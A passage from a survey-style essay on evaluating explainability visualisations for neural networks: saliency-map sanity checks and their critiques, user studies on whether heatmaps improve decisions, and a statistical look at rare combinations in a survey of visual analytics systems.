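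- *Randomise the weights.* The researcher computes a heatmap for the trained network, replaces the weights of the last layer with random numbers and computes the heatmap again. The researcher then does the same for the layer before, and so on down to the first. If the heatmap explains what the network learned, it should change a lot.
- *Randomise the labels.* The researcher shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a second network on them. This network can memorise the training set (Adebayo and colleagues trained theirs to over 95% accuracy) but can only guess on new images. Its heatmaps should differ from those of a network that learned the real labels.

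One measure of the change is Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks the n pixels by score in both maps and compares the ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of pixel i. The coefficient ρ is 1 when the two orders are the same and about 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose four pixels score 2, −1, 0.5 and 0 before randomisation and −2, 1, −0.5 and 0 afterwards. The order has reversed, so ρ is −1. But many programs discard the signs, which makes the two maps identical and ρ equal to 1.

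Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the tests. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network, failed. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM. The maps from the two failed methods barely changed even when every weight was random.

The results were mixed for gradients multiplied by the input and for integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one before multiplying. The signs of the scores changed almost at once, but the shape of the object was still visible after several blocks of layers were randomised. The shape remained because multiplying by the input keeps pixels with the value 0 blank whatever the weights are.

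The tests became popular, and two later papers argue that people read too much into them. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the result depends on the task. If an image contains only a digit, a random network may well respond to the digit, and so should a trained one, so similar maps are not evidence against the method. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the right map is known and differs from what a random network would produce. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both halves for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed. The result shows that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, but not that it will do so on ordinary photographs.

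Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two further objections. First, random noise scores very well, because one noisy map never resembles the next. Second, randomising the upper layers shouldn't change the whole map. If no hidden neuron of the digit classifier responds to a certain corner pixel, that pixel can't affect the output whatever the output layer's weights are, so a faithful map has to leave it blank both before and after randomisation.

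Binder and colleagues also compared the sanity checks with an occlusion test, which blurs the highest-scoring regions first and measures how quickly the prediction weakens. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did clearly better than plain gradients on this test, whereas weight randomisation ranked them the other way round. They conclude that randomisation shouldn't be the only reason to choose or reject a method, which seems right. A map that never changes when the weights are randomised is still a serious warning, but the size of the change is a poor way to rank methods whose maps do change.

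Researchers still use the tests, with varied results:

- *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity after randomisation for the maps of its own image transformer.
- *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image classifier. The maps of one of its methods, SplitLRP, hardly changed, with a rank correlation of about 1.00.
- *FedXCrop* (2026) tested a network that detects crop diseases on 40 images. With only the final classifier randomised, the correlation was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's correlation was still 0.81 after the next block and fell to 0.32 only after further blocks.
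- *GNN-VIEW* (2026) tested explanations of a weather model against five randomised copies, and reports that gradients multiplied by the input performed well.

In *FedXCrop*, SmoothGrad pointed to the diseased spots more often than Grad-CAM did, but this is weaker evidence in its favour than it would normally be. *FedXCrop* attributes much of SmoothGrad's map to simple image structure, such as edges or contrast, rather than to what the classifier learned, and a diseased spot on a leaf probably stands out in any case. *GNN-VIEW* usefully extends the test by also comparing each map with the input itself, which can reveal such copying directly.

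*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes extending the idea to other explanation methods. A researcher would run the same analysis on many randomised networks and accept a finding only if it was stronger than chance alone would produce. For probing, which trains a small model to read information from activations, this comparison eliminated some false discoveries and made other effects much smaller. A similar test would suit the clusters and diagrams of learned features.

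Passing such tests is a minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that a method can pass both of the 2018 checks and still be uninformative for the task. Whether it is informative depends partly on who uses it.

### Do people make better decisions?

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether visualisations help users with 320 people recruited online. Each participant saw a photograph, the label a network had given it and the network's confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Half judged everyday images from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, and the other half judged breeds of dog.

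Each participant was in one of five groups. One group saw no explanation beyond the confidence score. Two groups saw attribution maps, one from Grad-CAM and the other from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small region that best supports the label. A fourth group saw a map from a separate program that highlights the most prominent object without using the classifier. The last group saw the three training images of the predicted class whose network activations were closest to the photograph's. A third of the photographs had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and a third were adversarial, with tiny pixel changes that made the network mislabel them.

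| Shown with the confidence score | Correct decisions, ImageNet | Correct decisions, dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, participants did significantly better with the nearest images than with Grad-CAM or the map of the prominent object. The advantage over Grad-CAM was 3.5 percentage points, about half the typical difference between two participants. Participants did about as well with no explanation as with Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM also did no better than a map that doesn't depend on the classifier, so any information it gave about the network made little difference to these decisions.

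On the dog images, people did significantly worse with extremal perturbation or the nearest images than with no explanation, by 5.0 and 4.5 points respectively. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a heatmap often marks a large part of the dog without identifying a distinctive feature, and that the nearest images may show a breed that a layperson can't tell from the right one. On adversarial dog images, both kinds of explanation tended to make people accept the wrong label.

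These percentages depend on the mixture of photographs, on which the network made far more errors than it normally does. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated the results for the original datasets, without adversarial images. On ImageNet, a program that accepted every label above a fixed confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the confidence score reached 84.8%, and the best group with a heatmap reached 88.8%, so heatmaps may be more helpful in ordinary use than the table suggests. On dogs, the nearest images now gave the best result, 82.9% against 81.1% for the program alone. So whether examples help or harm depends on how often someone is trying to fool the network.

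In a small follow-up with 11 machine-learning researchers, accuracy was again higher with nearest images (76.7%, six people) than with Grad-CAM (68.0%, five people). With so few people, one or two unusual participants could account for much of the gap.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared people's accuracy with three automatic scores that measure how well a heatmap covers the labelled object. The correlations were at most 0.22, and most were close to zero, so a developer who improves a heatmap's score can't assume that people will make better decisions with it.

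That study compared methods that differ in many ways. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied only the correctness of the explanation. They invented a classifier that sorts time series into two classes according to a known part of the curve, and overlaid a heatmap on each curve. Depending on the group, the heatmap covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the correct stretch. The 200 participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the classifier's answers for another 20 without feedback. The curves had no real-world meaning, so participants couldn't rely on common sense as they can with photographs of birds.

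Participants predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%. Their accuracy did not drop further between 70% and 55%, and the comparison of 85% with 100% was inconclusive. So faithfulness matters to people, but a method that raises it by a few points may not make a noticeable difference. More discouragingly, even with perfect heatmaps, only some participants did well above chance. Some of those who predicted well also described the wrong rule when Baer and colleagues asked what the classifier used.

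Participants' ratings of their own understanding were related to their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct. This is a problem for the many evaluations that rely on ratings, because researchers seldom know how correct the explanations are. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), for example, asked people to rate heatmaps from three differently trained networks. The average trust rating rose from 2.02 for the ordinary network to 3.14 for the one whose training reduced noise in the maps. Participants praised the less noisy maps for matching the object better, but, as with the oxen and the grass, a map that matches the object isn't necessarily faithful.

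*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) tested whether adding saliency maps to another explanation helps experts. All the experts saw which human-named concepts the model had detected and could correct them. Those who also saw saliency maps were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 75% for the others, but the sample was too small for the difference to be significant. In a separate study with laypeople, the ability to correct the concepts did not significantly improve accuracy and sometimes led to too much trust in the model.

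### Do people read the graphic correctly?

When an explanation fails to help, these studies usually can't show whether it contained too little information or people misunderstood it. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) tested more directly whether a heatmap communicates its target. It showed 200 people a heatmap over a photograph with at least two kinds of object and asked them to name the one the model was focusing on. However, someone can name the highlighted object without knowing why it mattered.

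Nuthalapati and colleagues, whose scatter plots and beeswarm plots of diabetes data appeared earlier, give three reasons why readers go wrong. Readers may misread a chart, for instance by looking for a value on an axis when colour represents it. The chart may not suit the question. The conclusion may also be too vague to check, such as "blood pressure matters a lot".

Their program starts from the reader's own conclusion and works back to a suitable chart:

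1. The reader writes a conclusion in ordinary language.
2. A language model sorts it into one of three types: reading a value, relating a feature's values to its attributions, or comparing features. It then fills in a template, and the reader supplies anything missing from a menu. "Contributes in most patients" might become "more patients have a positive attribution than a negative one".
3. The program dims the parts of the original chart that don't bear on the conclusion.
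4. If another chart would suit the conclusion better, the program adds it. Its instructions to the language model include established design guidelines, such as preferring scatter plots to bar charts for correlations.

Nuthalapati and colleagues tried the program with 25 people online. Only 44% said they could interpret the conclusions from the original charts alone, and 84% called the additions very helpful. When participants missed a wrong conclusion using the original chart, they spotted the mistake 56% of the time after seeing the additions. Three other people in supervised sessions agreed that the program encouraged careful thought, but sometimes couldn't see how a new chart related to the conclusion.

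The 56% is the most interesting figure because it measures errors rather than opinions. But Nuthalapati and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary, and it had no comparison group that looked at the original chart a second time, which would have led some people to find the mistake too. Participants saw a reworded conclusion, highlighting and sometimes a new chart at the same time, so the improvement can't be credited to the chart alone.

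### Testing the encoding alone

To test an encoding, a researcher has to draw the same scores in different ways and show each drawing to comparable readers. Nguyen and colleagues' study doesn't do this, because a heatmap and three photographs of birds contain different information. *SketchXplain* (2026) comes closer. It showed 176 people facial expressions as heatmaps, sketches or photographs with all but the important regions masked, for a sixth of a second or less, and asked which expression they conveyed. But as *SketchXplain* acknowledges, the masked photographs reveal parts of the original image that the heatmaps don't. If people recognise more expressions from the photographs, this extra information may be why.

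Two studies kept the explanation fixed and changed only how it was drawn, but both are narrow. Schuff and colleagues showed the same word scores as coloured text and as bars, and found that bars removed the influence of word length on how important people thought a word was. They didn't measure whether people made better decisions. In *See What I Mean?* (2025), people with and without visual impairments used heatmaps to judge whether an image classifier's predictions were correct. The study varied only the colour scale, including one scale designed for accessibility, so it can't show whether position or length would have worked better than colour.

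Baer and colleagues' task would be a good basis for a fuller test. One group could see the important stretch of each curve as a coloured background, and another could see the same scores as bars below the curve. Both groups would then predict the classifier's answers. Repeating the test with heatmaps and bars that are only 70% correct would also show whether a clearer drawing helps people notice a bad explanation or makes them more likely to believe it.

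## Which combinations of model usage and visual encoding are rare?

Showing that a combination is rare requires knowing how many systems use it and how many were surveyed. No survey counts the systems for every combination of model usage and visual encoding. Wang and colleagues don't classify charts, and Hohman and colleagues have no separate category for heatmaps. La Rosa and colleagues record the charts in each of the 67 systems they survey, and they give totals for some combinations in the text.

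The numbers in the table below come from that text. "At least" precedes the number of systems the text cites as examples, and "no count" means it gives no total. The named programs are examples from Hohman and colleagues.

| Use (number of systems) | Heatmap or matrix | Node-link or flow diagram | Scatter plot after dimensionality reduction | Line or bar chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | No count | No count (TensorFlow Playground) | No count (Visualizing MNIST) | No count (Teachable Machine) |
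| Design and training | No count | No count (DGMTracker) | No count (DeepEyes) | No count (TensorBoard) |
| Learned features (22) | No count (CNNVis) | At least 7 | Frequent | No count |
| Attribution, images (12) | 12 | 3 | 5 | At least 1 |
| Attribution, text (15) | No count | Most | Uncommon | No count |
| Attribution, time series (9) | No count | No count | Common | Widely used |
| Explanation by example (7) | Some | Some | 0 (doubtful) | No count |
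| Counterfactuals (8) | No count | At least 1 | At least 1 | At least 1 |
| Model behaviour (13 or 18) | No count | At least 4 | 8 | At least 1 |
| Correction and steering | No count | No count | No count | No count |

Most cells have no total, so the table can't show which combination is rarest. All 12 systems in the row for attribution on images use a heatmap, and the other encodings in that row are additions to it.

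Some visual encodings are rare for every model usage. La Rosa and colleagues found few systems with treemaps (nested rectangles), box plots or tree diagrams. A treemap needs a hierarchy, which activations and attribution scores don't have unless a program first clusters them. Treemaps can still be suitable for clustered data. DendroMap, which Wang and colleagues describe, clusters a large collection of images and displays the clusters as a treemap. Its makers noticed that the photographs labelled "sunscreen" often showed people with lighter skin, a coincidence that could mislead a classifier.

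### Who the systems serve and what they allow

La Rosa and colleagues give much more complete totals for users, interaction and fields of application than for charts. A system can appear in several rows of the next table, but it belongs to only one user group and one level of interaction.

| | All | Architects | Trainers | End users | Observation only | Editing inputs | Editing the model | Specific field |
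|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 40 | 13 | 17 | 10 | 19 | 13 | 8 | 16 |
| Learned features | 22 | 11 | 10 | 0 | 17 | No count | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation by example | 7 | No count | No count | 1 | 2 | No count | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Counterfactuals | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Model behaviour | 13 or 18 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 11 | 5 | 1 or 2 | 8 |
| All systems | 67 | 27 | 30 | 10 | 37 | 20 | 10 | 19 |

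Only ten of the 67 systems serve end users. All ten use feature attribution, and none shows learned features or model behaviour. None of the 19 systems for a specific field, such as games, linguistics or medicine, shows learned features either. More than half of all the systems let people look at a model without changing its input or internals.

The intended users of attribution systems also vary with the type of data. Five of the nine systems for time series serve end users, and the survey places four of these in health care. Only one of the 12 systems for images serves end users. So the heatmap over a photograph, probably the best-known visualization in the field, seldom appears in an interactive system for people without a background in deep learning.

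Some of these totals contradict each other. For model behaviour, the interaction figures support the higher of the survey's two counts, because 11 systems for observation and five for editing inputs already make 16. For learned features, the survey counts 22 systems in one place, but its user groups add up to 21. The survey also reports that no system for explanation by example uses dimensionality reduction, although it says that one of those systems, Seq2Seq-Vis, uses the technique to lay out a model's states. That cell of the first table therefore reflects a problem with the survey's coding rather than a real absence of such systems.

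### How surprising is an empty cell?

With 22 systems for learned features and ten for end users, some overlap would be likely if the two labels had nothing to do with each other. The expected number of systems with both labels is:

10 × 22 / 67 ≈ 3.28

To find the chance of no overlap at all, imagine drawing the ten end-user systems at random from the 67. All ten would have to come from the 45 systems that don't show learned features:

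P(0) = (45/67) × (44/66) × … × (36/58) ≈ 0.013

This is the hypergeometric probability of zero, so about one in 78 random draws would leave the cell empty. With 21 learned-feature systems instead of 22, the probability rises only to 0.016.

The classification of one program, ShapeShop, matters more. Hohman and colleagues list it among the tools for non-experts. La Rosa and colleagues say it comes closest of the learned-features systems to supporting end users, but they don't count it as an end-user system. If they had, there would be 11 end-user systems with one overlap, and the chance of one overlap or none would be about 0.063. Few researchers would consider that strong evidence of a pattern.

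The calculation also doesn't account for how the systems were labeled. When a paper didn't name its intended users, La Rosa and colleagues inferred them from its evaluation or general description. Someone labeling the systems who considers learned features difficult might therefore assign a system to trainers because it shows such features, and the cell would then be empty partly because of the labeling.

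Going by the citations in La Rosa and colleagues' text, only five of the 40 attribution systems also show learned features. If ten systems were drawn at random from those 40, the expected number showing learned features would be 10 × 5/40 = 1.25, and the chance of none would be about 0.22. Since all ten end-user systems use attribution, it is unsurprising that none shows learned features. It is much more surprising that all ten use attribution, which would happen by chance with a probability of about 0.003.

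Chance is a less plausible explanation for the gap in specific fields. None of the 19 systems for specific fields shows learned features. A random sample of 19 from all 67 systems would include about six that do, and the chance of it including none is about 0.0001. Sixteen of the 19 use attribution, which explains part of the gap. But even if 16 systems were drawn at random from the 40 with attribution and three from the other 27, the chance that none would show learned features is only about 0.003.

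These probabilities do not show that researchers neglected anything. The 67 systems passed a particular set of rules and are not a random sample of all visualisations. Some cells in a table will also be empty by chance, since five kinds of explanation and three user groups already make 15 combinations. A small probability is a good reason to look for a cause, but neglect is only one possibility.

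### Which uses get new designs?

Rare uses of a model can still have inventive drawings, while feature attribution, which is common, mostly relies on standard charts. The only custom charts La Rosa and colleagues found for attribution on images were an enhanced bar chart and an augmented video. The main exception is attention, which needs custom charts because an ordinary heatmap is not enough to show weights across many layers at once. Attention Flows, for example, uses a radial drawing.

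There are more new designs for learned features. Fourteen of the 22 systems have a view meant as the starting point for exploring what a network has learned, and most of these views are new or customised. They include five versions of the Sankey diagram, two of the node-link diagram, and CNN2DT's drawing of its decision tree. The new designs are mainly overviews of the network. To show what a single neuron responds to, most systems still use image patches, artificial images or word clouds.

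For explanation by example and counterfactuals, researchers have focused mostly on algorithms that find suitable samples. Many systems show these samples as a list or table. Exceptions include enhanced word sequences for text and the parallel coordinates in DECE, the only system that uses counterfactuals as its main explanation.

Systems devoted only to model behaviour mostly use standard node-link diagrams and t-SNE plots, while those that combine it with attribution tend to have custom charts. Scatter plots after dimensionality reduction are common, but only two of the 67 systems customise them. One is GNNLens, which replaces the points with glyphs.

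New visual encodings also rarely accompany new computations. Among the learned-feature systems, La Rosa and colleagues found the two together only in Summit. They suggest that designers may treat visual encoding and computation as separate ways of explaining a model, or may want to spare users from learning two unfamiliar things at once. The second suggestion seems sensible for a program that people use occasionally. A designer may therefore choose a standard chart deliberately, so that users can concentrate on an unfamiliar computation.

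### How far do the systems lag behind new architectures?

Some combinations may be rare because visual analytics systems tend to appear years after the networks they explain. La Rosa and colleagues found a median delay of four years between the first publication of a type of network and the publication of a visual analytics system that explains it. The middle half of the delays were between two and six years.

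The median gap between a model and the system that explains it was two years for transformers and four years for recurrent networks. BertViz, which explains transformers, appeared in 2019, and the survey dates the models it covers to the same year. A quarter of the gaps for recurrent networks were 20 years or more, and two systems from 2020 explain recurrent networks that were 23 years old.

A long gap doesn't necessarily mean that researchers were slow. People still used recurrent networks in 2020, so a new system for them could be timely and still add a long gap to the statistics. The measure can also make the field look faster than it is, because it leaves out network types that have no system yet. It would be more informative to measure only the time until the first system for each type, and to list the types that still have none.

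The systems also lag in their explanation methods. Only five include popular methods such as SHAP, Grad-CAM or LIME, and others use older ones. One likely reason is that most of the people who build the systems come from visual analytics. Of the 234 authors, La Rosa and colleagues assign 170 to that field, and only 23 had published at least two papers on explainable AI.

Software is another obstacle. There is no standard way to connect the libraries that run networks to those that draw charts, so developers have to adapt each program to new models separately. They often can't start from an existing program either, because only 23 of the 67 papers came with source code.

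Because the median lag is four years, many systems for networks introduced around 2018 would have appeared too late to be counted in the tables. The survey was published in 2023, and the number of papers in its sample peaked in 2020, at 19.

### What explains the gaps, and have later systems filled them?

A cell may be empty because the survey excluded such work, because the combination doesn't suit the intended users or data, or because nobody has tried it. A single later system can show that a combination is possible, but not that it has become common.

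Visualizations of learned features for end users are rare partly because La Rosa and colleagues left out teaching tools such as CNN Explainer. Such visualizations may also be a poor fit for everyday decisions. Someone whose loan application a bank has refused wants to know why, and a collection of patterns that excite a neuron doesn't explain that. But a hospital choosing between two classifiers might well want to know what each has learned, and there is no obvious reason why visualizing learned features should fail for that purpose.

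Later work has not clearly filled this gap. ConceptViz lets people search for features in ordinary words, but its test users already understood sparse autoencoders. Neuronpedia is open to the public, but that doesn't show that visitors without a technical background understand what they find.

*Learned features in specific fields.* La Rosa and colleagues suspect that learned features are less useful to experts who know little about machine learning, and they ask for more research on this. Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the rarity, because eight of the 19 systems for specific fields use model behaviour, which is hardly simpler. Several of these examine programs that play games, where users want to reconstruct a strategy and a heatmap of one moment isn't enough. This suggests that experts will accept a complicated explanation if it answers their question. Whether learned features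 could answer experts' questions in fields such as medicine is largely untested in this sample, so the gap is best read as a lack of attempts.

*Learned features with editing of the model.* None of the ten systems that let users change a model covers learned features. The expected overlap is again 3.28, because the numbers are the same as for end users. ConceptViz, published in 2025, has since filled this gap by letting a user strengthen or suppress a feature, so the combination is workable. Earlier systems may have lacked a good target for editing, because a single neuron often has several meanings.

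*Watching what a network learns.* La Rosa and colleagues found only a couple of systems that show how learned features develop during training, and they say the ability to observe training in real time is barely present. Their survey makes such systems look rarer than they are because it excluded work on monitoring and improving performance. Hohman and colleagues describe several tools for use during training, including ML-o-scope, which replays training as a time lapse to help developers choose better settings. These tools show that watching training is useful and feasible, but a falling loss or a stable filter doesn't explain what the network has learned.

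The large amount of data accounts for much of the remaining gap. iNNspector (2024) helps developers compare versions of a model after training, but it doesn't help them understand a training run while it is still going.

*Image heatmaps for end users.* Researchers have shown heatmaps to hundreds of laypeople in experiments, but many of these displays were static, and the survey included only interactive systems. Designers also have reason to hesitate, because Grad-CAM made little difference in Nguyen and colleagues' main experiment. Interaction might help, for instance by letting users cover a highlighted region and watch the prediction change, but building more of these systems would be premature without testing whether it does.

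*Counterfactuals without editing.* No counterfactual system limits its users to observation. This is weak evidence of neglect, since designers seem to have good reason to avoid the combination. People usually want a counterfactual to find out what happens if they change something. A program could search a dataset for the closest sample with a different prediction and display it, but a user who couldn't enter new values or hold constant the ones that can't change would get much less from it.

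*Model behaviour for end users.* The difference between the two counts matters most for this cell. With 18 model behaviour systems, the chance of finding none among ten end-user systems is about 0.033, but with 13 it is almost 0.1. Whether the cell stays empty also depends on the inclusion rules. Mohinta and Cardona's 2026 dashboard of silent failures shows a pattern in a model's behaviour to scientists who may know little about deep learning, but La Rosa and colleagues would probably exclude it because it assesses the model's outputs without connecting the errors to anything the network has learned.

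*Graphs and mixed data.* These gaps appear in more than one survey. La Rosa and colleagues found only four attribution systems for mixed data, such as images with text. Wang and colleagues count papers by data type and task, and a few of their totals show how uneven the coverage is:

| Data | Assessing the model's output | Assessing input quality | Analysing bias | Generating inputs directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
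| Tables | 26 | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Sequences | 21 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Images and other arrays | 31 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Graphs | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mixed data | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

These totals include older kinds of model. The low numbers for graphs and mixed data, including the zeros, partly reflect how few papers deal with such data at all. The column for bias is more informative. Tables have nine papers and sequences only one, although the two types have similar numbers of papers on assessing output. Wang and colleagues point out that a table often has a column for gender or race, which the analyst can use to form groups. A collection of texts usually doesn't, so someone has to define the groups first. Checking for bias is therefore harder with text, but not unsuitable, and FairRankVis adapts the task even to graphs. It groups nodes with similar ranking scores so that a reader doesn't mistake a tiny difference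 in score for a large difference in rank.

Another gap is in generating new inputs indirectly, which means encoding existing ones as short lists of numbers, changing those numbers and decoding the result. All five papers that do this in Wang and colleagues' sample work with images or similar arrays. DeepVID, for example, produces a smooth series of digits between a 4 and a 9 to find where a classifier's prediction changes. Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the success of encoding and decoding networks for images. Work on other data may therefore be held back by a lack of good decoders rather than a lack of suitable charts.
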